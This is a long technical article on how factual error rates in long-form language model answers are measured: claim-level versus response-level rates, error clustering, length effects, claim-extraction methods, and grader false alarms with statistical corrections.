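The rankings differ more for unconfirmed claims. DeepSeek with Pi had the fourth-lowest share of unconfirmed claims but the fourteenth-lowest share of responses containing one. GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness ranked tenth by claims and fourth by responses. The table compares these two with three other configurations. The column for independent claims gives the formula's result for each configuration's average number of claims.

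| Configuration | Claims per response | Share of claims unconfirmed | Responses with an unconfirmed claim | Same share if claims were independent | Unconfirmed claims per affected response | Share held by the worst 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 1.38% | 13.5% | 36% | 3.3 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pi | 49.2 | 3.52% | 24.8% | 83% | 7.0 | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.9 | 4.25% | 60.9% | 96% | 5.1 | 62% |
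| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 1.98% | 66.5% | 92% | 3.8 | 48% |
| DuMate | 38.7 | 25.76% | 90.0% | over 99% | 11.1 | 38% |

If unconfirmed claims occurred independently, 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses with Pi and 92% of DeepSeek's would have contained at least one. The actual shares were 25% and 67%, so most of the gap between the two models comes from how tightly GPT-5.6 Sol's unconfirmed claims cluster in the same responses. One likely cause is that it sometimes answered without looking anything up. It made no recorded tool calls in 15.2% of its responses, and 14.8% of its responses had no grounded claims. For DeepSeek, both figures were 0.4%. A claim can be unconfirmed only if the trace doesn't support it, so when a model skips its research, every claim in the response is at risk of being unconfirmed.

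Across configurations, the 10% of questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted for 38% to 93% of all unconfirmed claims. The middle and lower shares are better evidence of clustering than the highest ones. GPT-6 Luna had the 93% share, but only about 27 of its 230 responses contained any unconfirmed claims, so the worst 23 were bound to hold most of them. The worst tenth of Kimi K3's responses held 62% of its unconfirmed claims, compared with about 21% if the claims had fallen at random on responses of equal length.

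Zhou and colleagues conclude that reviewers can target specific responses, which would save a great deal of work. But they identified the worst questions only after grading every claim, so a reviewer would need an earlier signal, such as whether the model ran any searches.

### The same question at different lengths

Researchers can test whether length itself makes claims less reliable by keeping the question fixed and changing only the length they ask for. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their automatic grader split each answer into claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and ran a Google search for any that Wikipedia didn't support.

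Longer answers were less accurate. In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words. The claim-level error rate therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in the biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% in the descriptions, a relative increase of more than 60% in both.

If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains eight to nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error both because they make more claims and because each claim is more likely to be false.

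The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the error rate among the added claims alone. The estimate assumes that longer biographies repeat the claims of the shorter ones, with the same accuracy, and then add others. On that assumption, 10.1% of the claims added between 100 and 200 words would be false, as would 10.6% of those added between 200 and 500 words. Accuracy would therefore be highest in the first hundred words and roughly constant from there to 500 words.

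Measurements within the biographies fit this. In the first sentence, which usually gives a person's nationality, occupation and date of birth, 97% of claims were supported, compared with 92% in the second sentence and 91% across all sentences after the first.

The grader may have contributed to the decline. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, and longer biographies contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm online even when they are true. Earlier studies that Zhao and colleagues cite had mixed results. Several found more errors later in long texts, but one study of models that describe images found no more hallucinations in longer descriptions.

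### Why the added claims are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies: that early errors cause later ones (error propagation), that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, and that it runs out of facts it can state reliably.

They tested error propagation in two ways. They first coded each response as a sequence, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one, and measured how strongly each position correlated with later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the correlation between neighbouring claims was 0.18, with the same drop for claims further apart.

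They then planted errors by changing facts in the first sentence of a biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. For instance, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the second sentence barely changed (92.0% to 91.5%), and the precision of the text after the first sentence rose slightly (90.8% to 91.2%).

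A wrong birth date in a biography doesn't make the other claims wrong. Confusing the person with someone of the same name would be a harder test, because that mistake could make many of the claims wrong.

These results are compatible with the strong clustering in *AgenticFinBench* because the two studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues' correlation compares each claim with the average of its own response, so it doesn't capture differences between responses, such as one biography being 40% wrong and another entirely right. Errors can therefore cluster heavily in certain responses without one error causing the next, for instance because the subject is obscure or the system did no research.

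The length of the preceding text also made little difference. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the precision of the career section rose slightly as the first section grew.

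The remaining explanation is what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. A model can fill a short answer with the facts it recalls most reliably, but a longer answer also requires facts it recalls less reliably. To test this, they compared two ways of getting the same amount of text on the same topics. In one, GPT-4o wrote a 400-word answer on one topic, such as early life, and a separate 400-word answer on another, such as career. In the other, each 400-word answer covered both topics, with 200 words on each.

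Answers covering two topics were more accurate than answers covering one, for every pair of topics. Precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. In both cases, the share of false claims fell by about a sixth. The answers were equally long, so overall length can't explain the difference, but the model had to say less about each topic when it covered two.

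This is good evidence that asking for more detail on one topic lowers accuracy, but only indirect evidence about which facts the model has learned. One of the paper's examples fits the theory poorly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly stated that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, while the 100-word version dated the appointment to February 2010. GPT-4o apparently recalled the same fact inconsistently rather than running out of facts.

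Facts exhaustion may also explain why Kimi K3's claims were about equally reliable in short and long answers. GPT-4o wrote without search, and the prompt set the length regardless of how many facts it had learned about the subject. Kimi K3 could look up new facts on the web and in financial databases, and it was not given a set word count, so its answers could be longer where there was more to report. If this is right, requests for a fixed length should reduce accuracy most for models without search and for subjects on which they have learned few facts.

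### Several facts in one answer

Zhao and colleagues let the model pick which facts to include, so a long answer contained different claims from a short one. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, kept the facts the same. They wrote five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each topic's questions both one at a time and all together in a single response.

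All the models except the two smallest, which did badly both ways, were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of facts were right in one format and wrong in the other, and most of these were right alone and wrong in the combined answer. A good score on short questions therefore overstates how accurately a small model will state the same facts in a longer answer.

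Accuracy also fell with a fact's position in a combined answer, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 percentage points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model.

The order of the questions may also matter because a language model wrote them from the Wikipedia article. If it worked through the article from the top, the fifth question would tend to cover a less prominent fact than the first. Shuffling the questions, or comparing the error rate at each position with the rate when the same questions are asked alone, would separate these explanations.

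The fall in accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that preceding text made no difference. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is much more capable than models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The tasks differ too. A model writing a biography can omit dates missing from its knowledge, but the smaller models had to answer five specific questions. Facts exhaustion can't explain the decline either, because the questions determined which facts the models had to give.

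Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect facts came in streaks. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, the next was correct 24% of the time, compared with 45%. They interpret this as momentum, in which errors lead to more errors, and connect it to earlier work on "snowballing", where a model produces further false claims to support a wrong one.

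But streaks like these would appear even if no answer influenced another. Suppose half the topics are familiar and half are obscure, and a model answers each question independently, getting 60% right on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost always familiar, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being correct. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is usually obscure, and the chance is about 24%. These figures are close to the reported ones, and the study did use an even mix of popular and obscure topics.

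Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on cause and effect because they planted an error in an early claim while keeping the subject the same. They found almost no effect on later claims. The cause of the clustering matters for prevention because correcting the first error would prevent others if errors snowball, but not if they cluster because some topics are obscure to the model.

### Instructions to be brief

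Asking for shorter answers, which these experiments might seem to support, can increase errors when the question contains a false assumption. For *Phare*, a test from the AI company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and misleading online posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but a model invented a secret agreement between France and Italy.

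The models received either a neutral instruction or one asking for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made them worse at resisting misinformation. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest drop in resistance was 20%.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false assumption, explain the error and give the correct information. That is plausible, but Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test it directly, and a rebuttal can be as short as "There is no such plan." The instruction might instead make a model more likely to supply whatever the question asks for, such as the name of a country, without checking the question's assumptions.

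*Phare* and the GPT-4o experiment measured different outcomes, so their results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of claims that were true in answers to sound questions, where extra length mostly added less certain details. Graders in *Phare*'s misinformation test judged whether the response as a whole resisted a false premise. A brief answer of "Italy" makes one false claim, while a longer answer that corrects the premise may make several claims, all true.

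Telling a model to be brief could therefore reduce the number of false details in its biographies but also make it more likely to accept a user's mistaken assumption. A test whose questions contain no mistaken assumptions would measure only the first effect.

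## Extracting and checking claims

Calculating either error rate requires deciding which statements in an answer count as claims and which of those claims are false. In tests of long answers, language models now make most of these decisions. Their mistakes affect the two rates differently, and one kind of mistake makes the model being tested look less reliable just because it writes more.

### One sentence, step by step

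Suppose a biography of Marie Curie contains the sentence "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, and her truly inspiring second prize, in chemistry, followed in 1912." The last date is wrong, since she won the chemistry prize in 1911. A checking program usually works in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims. Here there is one about the physics prize and one about the chemistry prize.
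2. Make each claim understandable alone. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", because the grader may see the claim without the rest of the biography.
3. Drop whatever nobody can check. Whether the second prize was inspiring is a matter of opinion.
4. Retrieve evidence. The program searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each prize.
5. Label each claim. The evidence supports the claim about physics and contradicts the one about chemistry.

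Graders can disagree even about this sentence. Henri Becquerel received half of the 1903 prize, so a grader who reads "shared with her husband" as "shared only with her husband" would mark a true claim as false.

### Four extraction methods

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later methods. It split biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. A language model proposed the splits, and human annotators revised them, dividing 18% of the proposed facts further and merging 34%. The boundaries between facts are therefore partly subjective.

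Three later methods keep the idea of splitting but change the steps around it.

| Method | Making claims understandable alone | Dropping what nobody can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | No separate step | No separate step | Wikipedia |
| SAFE (2024) | Rewrites vague references after splitting | Drops claims irrelevant to the question, but can keep opinions | Google Search |
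| VeriScore (2024) | Gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences | Extracts only checkable claims | Google Search |
| Claimify (2025) | Adds implied context in brackets and discards ambiguous sentences | Removes uncheckable parts before splitting | None, because it only extracts claims |

FActScore's simple approach suits biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact about one person, but it works less well on other kinds of text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticized both FActScore and SAFE for treating everything in a text as a checkable claim. SAFE's output included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, instead looks for single events or states, along with the details of time and place needed to identify them.

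Claimify, from Microsoft Research, adds a step for ambiguous sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't settle which is meant, Claimify discards the sentence. It discarded at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with any of the models they tested.

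They also compared extraction methods on a set of 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD, the fourth method in the table below, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the source text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out or only implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
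| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers. A published number of claims per response is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the extraction method.

In an earlier comparison by Song and colleagues, people preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. They were asked which list had the most checkable and least uncheckable content, and a list can do well on that test while leaving out much of the answer. The table shows that VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable details by Metropolitansky and Larson's measure. Metropolitansky and Larson were comparing their own method with its rivals, and a language model did most of the scoring, though they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample they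 reviewed by hand.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original metric's two steps: it generates atomic facts, then validates them. For two of its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had its model o3 list every relevant claim as a self-contained sentence, leaving out fiction and listing repeated claims once. Another instance of o3 then checked the claims in groups of ten, with up to three web searches for each.

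OpenAI also gave the checking model the original prompt and response, and told it to count an error only if the evidence contradicts the response itself, not just the extracted claim. That way, mistakes the extractor makes when rewording a sentence don't count against the evaluated model. Like VeriScore, Zhou and colleagues' 2026 financial test leaves out opinions.

### How finer splitting changes the rates

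The program above split the Curie sentence into two claims:

- Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.

The second is false, so the claim-level error rate is 1/2, or 50%. A program that splits more finely might produce five:

- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Marie Curie won her physics prize in 1903.
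- Marie Curie shared her physics prize with her husband.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1912.

Only the last is false, so the error rate per claim is now 1/5, or 20%, although the sentence hasn't changed. If the sentence is the whole response, the response-level error rate is 100% both times.

Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting sentences into claims has no clear endpoint. A program could eventually extract "California exists" from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". Each trivial true claim lowers the error rate per claim but does not change the share of answers containing an error.

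Overlapping claims can push the claim-level rate back up. If the program also lists "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize came in 1912", the single wrong date makes two of six claims false, a rate of 33%. Overlap also makes errors look more clustered than they are, because one mistake appears as several false claims in the same response. Song and colleagues found such repetition in SAFE's output. SAFE extracted from one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

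Extraction changes the response-level rate only if it adds an error to a correct response or removes every error from a flawed one. If a program reduced the Curie sentence to "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry", it would drop the false date, and the response would count as free of errors. If the original sentence had the correct year but the program extracted "Marie Curie shared her chemistry prize with her husband", a correct response would appear to contain an error.

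Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also miss an error in how two facts are connected. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A program could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether one led to the other.

### One set of biographies, seven ways to split it

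Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting method matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each one into claims in seven ways. Five methods prompted a language model directly, with different instructions or examples. A sixth also gave the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, extracted claims from the sentence's grammar and used a language model only to turn them into readable sentences.

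The average biography yielded between 20.2 and 43.5 claims, depending on the method. The average FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. (FActScore also includes a penalty for short answers, which may account for some of the difference.)

Most of that range comes from PredPatt. The other six methods averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The method with the most claims produced twice as many as the method with the fewest, but both averaged 33.0%. The Curie example shows a large change because the finer split divided true material more than false material. Over thousands of biographies, a method that splits finely will tend to divide both.

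The choice of extraction method changed the number of errors found per response far more than the error rate per claim. For GPT-4, the method that extracted the fewest claims found 36.2 per biography, of which 54.8% were supported, while the method that extracted the most found 77.7, of which 51.1% were supported. That is roughly 16 unsupported claims per biography with the first method and 38 with the second, so almost every GPT-4 biography would contain at least one under either method.

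Poor extraction can change how models rank. Only 86% of the claims PredPatt extracted followed from their source sentences, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and "Rights are civil". GPT-4 scored highest of the 12 models under the other six methods but came third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and a version of the much weaker model Alpaca. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every extracted claim against its source sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support.

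Omitting claims has nearly the opposite effect from splitting them: it can leave the claim-level error rate accurate but understate how many responses contain an error. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and the extractor captures a random 56% of them, VeriScore's share in the Copilot test. The measured claim-level rate is still 5% on average, but the response-level rate falls from 64% to 44% because the grader has fewer chances to find an error.

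### Unsure, unsupported and irrelevant claims

Graders often can't tell whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from a range of model answers against Google Search results. The annotators found 176 supported and 9 contradicted. The other 135, or 42%, were inconclusive, mostly because the search results didn't mention some part of the claim. Some were too general to check, such as one that mentioned a 2019 systematic review on nicotine without specifying which one.

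Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues combined contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category for their later tests. The table shows how much difference this makes. Its last column assumes responses with ten independent claims and the same mix of labels.

| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Claim-level error rate | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|
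| Counted, but not as errors | 9 / 320 = 2.8% | 25% |
| Left out of the calculation | 9 / 185 = 4.9% | 25% |
| Counted as errors | 144 / 320 = 45% | over 99% |

Leaving out inconclusive claims raises the claim-level rate because the same errors are divided by fewer claims. It doesn't affect the response-level rate, because no response gains or loses an error. Counting inconclusive claims as errors raises both rates, and makes the response-level rate almost useless because nearly every long response contains something that a quick search can't confirm.

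OpenAI told its grader to answer "unsure" when the evidence was inconclusive or the claim ambiguous, but its description of the GPT-5 tests doesn't include a rule for counting those answers. The choice of rule hardly matters if "unsure" answers are rare, but if they are as common as in Song and colleagues' sample, the error rate per claim could be 1.7 times higher under one reasonable rule than under another.

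FActScore has a similar problem with irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues describe a sentence stating that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television programmes. The annotators divided it into eight claims and found four supported and two, about her appearances in particular programmes, unsupported. They labelled the other two irrelevant, because whether those programmes were television shows doesn't matter if she wasn't in them. The claim-level error rate for this sentence is 25% if irrelevant claims count as correct, 33% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as errors.

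The published FActScores match the third option. For PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering, an average of 64.9% of labels were "supported", 11.1% were "not supported" and 14.8% were "irrelevant". Refusals to answer accounted for the remaining 9.3%. The system's score of 71.5% equals 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8). Excluding the irrelevant claims would raise the score to about 85% and lower the apparent error rate from 28.5% to about 15%.

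PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question. When asked about John Estes, it described the actor William Estes. A reader might well want the score to reflect this bad answer, but the individual claims about William Estes may all be true.

### What agreement with people establishes

Developers usually validate an automatic grader by comparing its labels with human ones. For its tests on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. It did not report how many of the disagreements the grader got right.

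Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, reported in 2024 that its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of claims. They reviewed a sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

These checks suggest that a grader with web access can do better than hurried annotators, but they don't show that it is accurate enough to measure a low error rate. If SAFE was wrong in 24% of disagreements, and disagreements made up 28% of claims, it mislabelled at least 6.7% of all claims. Any claims that both SAFE and the annotators got wrong would add to this. At that rate, if 5% of a model's claims were false, SAFE would mislabel more claims than the model got wrong.

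High agreement can also arise by chance when most claims are true. If people mark 85% of claims as true and a grader marks 80% as true, they will agree on 71% even if their labels are unrelated. OpenAI doesn't publish these shares for its comparison, so readers can't tell how far its 75% agreement exceeds chance. People also judged only the claims that the grader extracted, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in claims that the grader didn't extract.

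Human annotators also disagree with each other. In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of them agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model that wrote the biography. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer because he had produced one music video. Some disagreement between people and a grader is therefore unavoidable, even if neither makes a clear mistake.

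A grader that judges individual claims well can still give the wrong overall share of supported claims. Min and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human labels on biographies from three systems. The table gives the share of claims that each grader labeled as supported.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
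| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Small LLaMA model with retrieved passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| The same LLaMA model with an additional statistical check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

ChatGPT was the best of these graders at identifying individual unsupported claims. But most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported, so it overrated ChatGPT's biographies by 7 percentage points. LLaMA with the additional check made more mistakes on individual claims, but they largely cancelled out, and its overall score was within half a percentage point of the human score.

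A grader may also make different mistakes on different models. LLaMA without the additional check estimated PerplexityAI's score almost exactly but overestimated ChatGPT's by 17 points, and so it ranked ChatGPT first. Current graders are surely better than these older ones, but the same problem can arise whenever two models write in different styles or about different subjects. To show that a grader can compare models fairly, a developer needs to validate it separately on each one.

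### False alarms and misses

A grader can mark a true claim as false (a false alarm) or a false claim as true (a miss). Let a be the share of true claims that it marks as false, and m the share of false claims that it marks as true.

Consider a model that makes no errors at all. If the grader's false alarms are independent, the earlier formula for independent errors applies, with a in place of e. The observed response-level error rate is:

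1 − (1 − a)^n

If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and these false alarms are independent, it will find an error in 9.6% of fully correct responses containing 10 claims and 26% of those containing 30. At 73 claims, the average for Kimi K3 in the financial test, the share is 52%. The measured error rate per claim is 1% in all three cases.

SAFE extracted about three times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, so the choice of extractor alone could account for a difference such as 10 versus 30 claims. Finer splitting gives an imperfect grader more chances to find errors that aren't there. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a related effect within single claims. Fact-checking accuracy was slightly lower when a claim counted as supported only if all its atomic parts were than when the claim was checked whole. The paper suggests this happens because splitting adds inessential parts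 that are hard to verify.

False alarms could also explain some of the gap that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. With a 1% false-alarm rate per claim, the share of an error-free model's responses that appear to contain an error would rise from 18% to 22% if its responses grew from 20 claims to 25. GPT-5.5 makes more claims, so the grader has more chances to mark a true claim as false, and some of the responses counted as containing an error may not contain one.

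A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for evidence on 30 claims about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and found that 3 were true. One concerned a memoir that appears in Google Books but not on the author's Wikipedia page. The 3 in 30 is a share of claims marked unsupported rather than of true claims, so it doesn't directly estimate a, but it suggests that false alarms are more likely on obscure subjects.

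Missing context can also lead a grader to mark a claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the program extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a grader may find that he opposes regulation in another field and mark the claim false.

They checked each claim twice, first as extracted and then with as much context as possible, to see how often context changes the verdict. Using Google Search, they found that 4.5% to 5.9% of claims, depending on the extraction method, were unsupported as extracted but supported in the fuller version. If the fuller verdicts are right, missing context alone causes more false alarms than the 1% in the example above. Another 6.5% to 7.4% of claims were supported as extracted but not in the fuller version, so checking only the extracted claim could miss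 an error.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors that are obvious from the whole answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines the lives of two men named Dick Hanley, one known for American football and the other for swimming. The paper reports that the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports each claim about one man or the other. Both error rates would therefore be zero for this paragraph, even though the person it describes never existed.

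### Why balanced mistakes still distort the response-level rate

With both kinds of mistake, the observed claim-level error rate is:

e_observed = a × (1 − e) + (1 − m) × e

The observed error rate per claim counts both the true claims that the grader wrongly marks as false and the false claims that it catches. If the grader marks as many true claims false as it marks false claims true, the mistakes cancel and the observed rate is correct. They don't cancel in the share of answers containing an error.

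Suppose 100 responses contain 20 claims each. Twenty of the responses contain five false claims each and the other 80 contain none, so the true rates are 5% of claims and 20% of responses. A grader misses 50 of the 100 false claims and wrongly marks 50 of the 1,900 true ones as false. It marks 100 claims as false in total, so the measured rate per claim is still 5%. But if its mistakes fall at random, about 53 of the 100 responses will appear to contain an error.

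The misses barely lower the response-level rate, because a response with five false claims still counts as flawed if the grader catches only one. But most of the false alarms fall in responses that had no errors, which raises the rate. A grader can therefore match the human claim-level score, as LLaMA nearly did on ChatGPT's biographies, and still be far off on the share of responses containing an error.

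False alarms also make improvements look smaller. Suppose a new model reduces the true claim-level error rate by 23%, from 5% to 3.85%. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims and misses 10% of false ones, the observed rate falls from 6.4% to 5.4%, a reduction of only 16%. Misses alone wouldn't have this effect, because they lower both models' rates by the same proportion. So if OpenAI's grader wrongly flagged true claims at a constant rate, GPT-5.5 may have reduced the true error rate by more than the reported 23%.

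### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If a developer knows a and m, rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives the true one:

e = (e_observed − a) / (1 − a − m)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a grader marks 5% of all claims as false, and it wrongly marks 3% of true claims as false and 20% of false claims as true, the true error rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%, and 58% of the claims marked as false are actually true.

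When errors are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, a. If a were 1% instead of 3%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 5.1%, almost twice as high. If a were 5%, the estimate would be zero, and above that it would be negative. A developer would need about 750 claims known to be true to measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

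The known labels usually come from people, who also make mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 3 of the labels were wrong. A correction based on such labels brings the grader's total closer to the annotators' total, but not necessarily closer to the truth. The correction also has to use mistake rates measured on the model and subject in question, since a rate from popular biographies may be far too low for obscure ones. It can't account for errors that the extractor left out.

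Correcting the response-level rate is harder, because it depends on which responses the mistakes fall in. If false alarms are spread evenly, a share A = 1 − (1 − a)^n of otherwise clean responses will contain at least one, and a rough correction is:

r = (r_observed − A) / (1 − A)

If each response contains 30 claims and the grader finds at least one error in 40% of responses, correcting for a 1% false-alarm rate per claim lowers that share to 19%. Correcting for a 1.5% rate lowers it to 6%, so a difference of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by a factor of about three. The correction also ignores errors the grader misses, which make the true share higher, and it subtracts too much if false alarms cluster in the same few responses.

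It is often better to have a person recheck every claim that the grader marked as false. In a test with 3,000 claims and an observed error rate of 5%, that is a feasible 150 claims. Rechecking them removes most false alarms, the mistakes that inflate the response-level rate most, without requiring any assumption about where they fall. It doesn't find misses, so the developer would also need to check a random sample of the 2,850 claims that the grader passed. If 2% of a sample of 300 were false, that would suggest about 57 missed errors in the whole test, which is substantial compared with the 150 claims the grader flagged.

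## Major errors, minor errors and errors that matter to the user

Both measures count all false claims equally, even when the grading is perfect. Suppose an answer about a painkiller makes 20 claims, including the maximum daily dose and the middle initial of the chemist who first made the drug. If either of these is the only error, the claim-level error rate is 5% and the answer counts as containing an error. But a wrong dose could put a reader in hospital, while a wrong initial would hardly matter to most readers.

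An evaluator can separate the two cases by weighting or by filtering. With weighting, the evaluator gives each claim a number for its importance, then divides the total weight of the false claims by the total weight of all claims. With filtering, the evaluator sets a severity threshold and ignores errors below it. In the table, the dose has ten times the weight of any other claim, so the weights add up to 29.

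| Measure | Only the initial is wrong | Only the dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 1/20 = 5% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Weighted claim-level error rate | 1/29 = 3.4% | 10/29 = 34% |
| Contains any error | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a major error | No | Yes |

### OpenAI's GPT-5 chart

In August 2025, OpenAI used a grader to identify major and minor errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. According to OpenAI, the claim-level rate counts both kinds of error, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

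OpenAI's chart also gives the number of correct claims per response. If the claim-level error rate is pooled across responses, we can use it to calculate the number of false claims. For o3, 7.7 correct claims would mean 7.7 / 0.873, or 8.8, claims in total, of which 1.12 are false.

| Model | Claims that are false | Correct claims per response | All claims per response (derived) | False claims per response (derived) | Responses with a major error |
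|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.34 | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.12 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.01 | 20.6% |

OpenAI reports that the share of false claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. In both comparisons, the share of responses with a major error fell more than the share of false claims, the opposite of what happened with GPT-5.5.

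False claims per response fell by 70% in the first pair of models and 38% in the second, partly because the newer models made about 15% fewer claims per response. They also gave fewer correct claims, about half a claim less per response in the first pair and nearly one less in the second.

Responses with a major error fell even more, so either a smaller share of the newer models' errors were major, or their major errors were more concentrated in the same responses.

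### Why the chart can't separate severity from clustering

If errors were independent, 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 70% of o3's would contain at least one error, major or minor. The published figures are 4.8% and 22.0%. They are lower partly because they leave out responses whose errors are all minor, and probably also because errors cluster in certain responses and response length varies.

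The chart doesn't contain enough information to say how much each contributes. Let q be the share of false claims that are major, and m the average number of major errors in the responses that have any. The number of major errors per response can be written in two ways, which must be equal:

q × (false claims per response) = m × (share of responses with a major error)

For o3, this gives q × 1.12 = m × 0.22. That is one equation with two unknowns, and very different values satisfy it:

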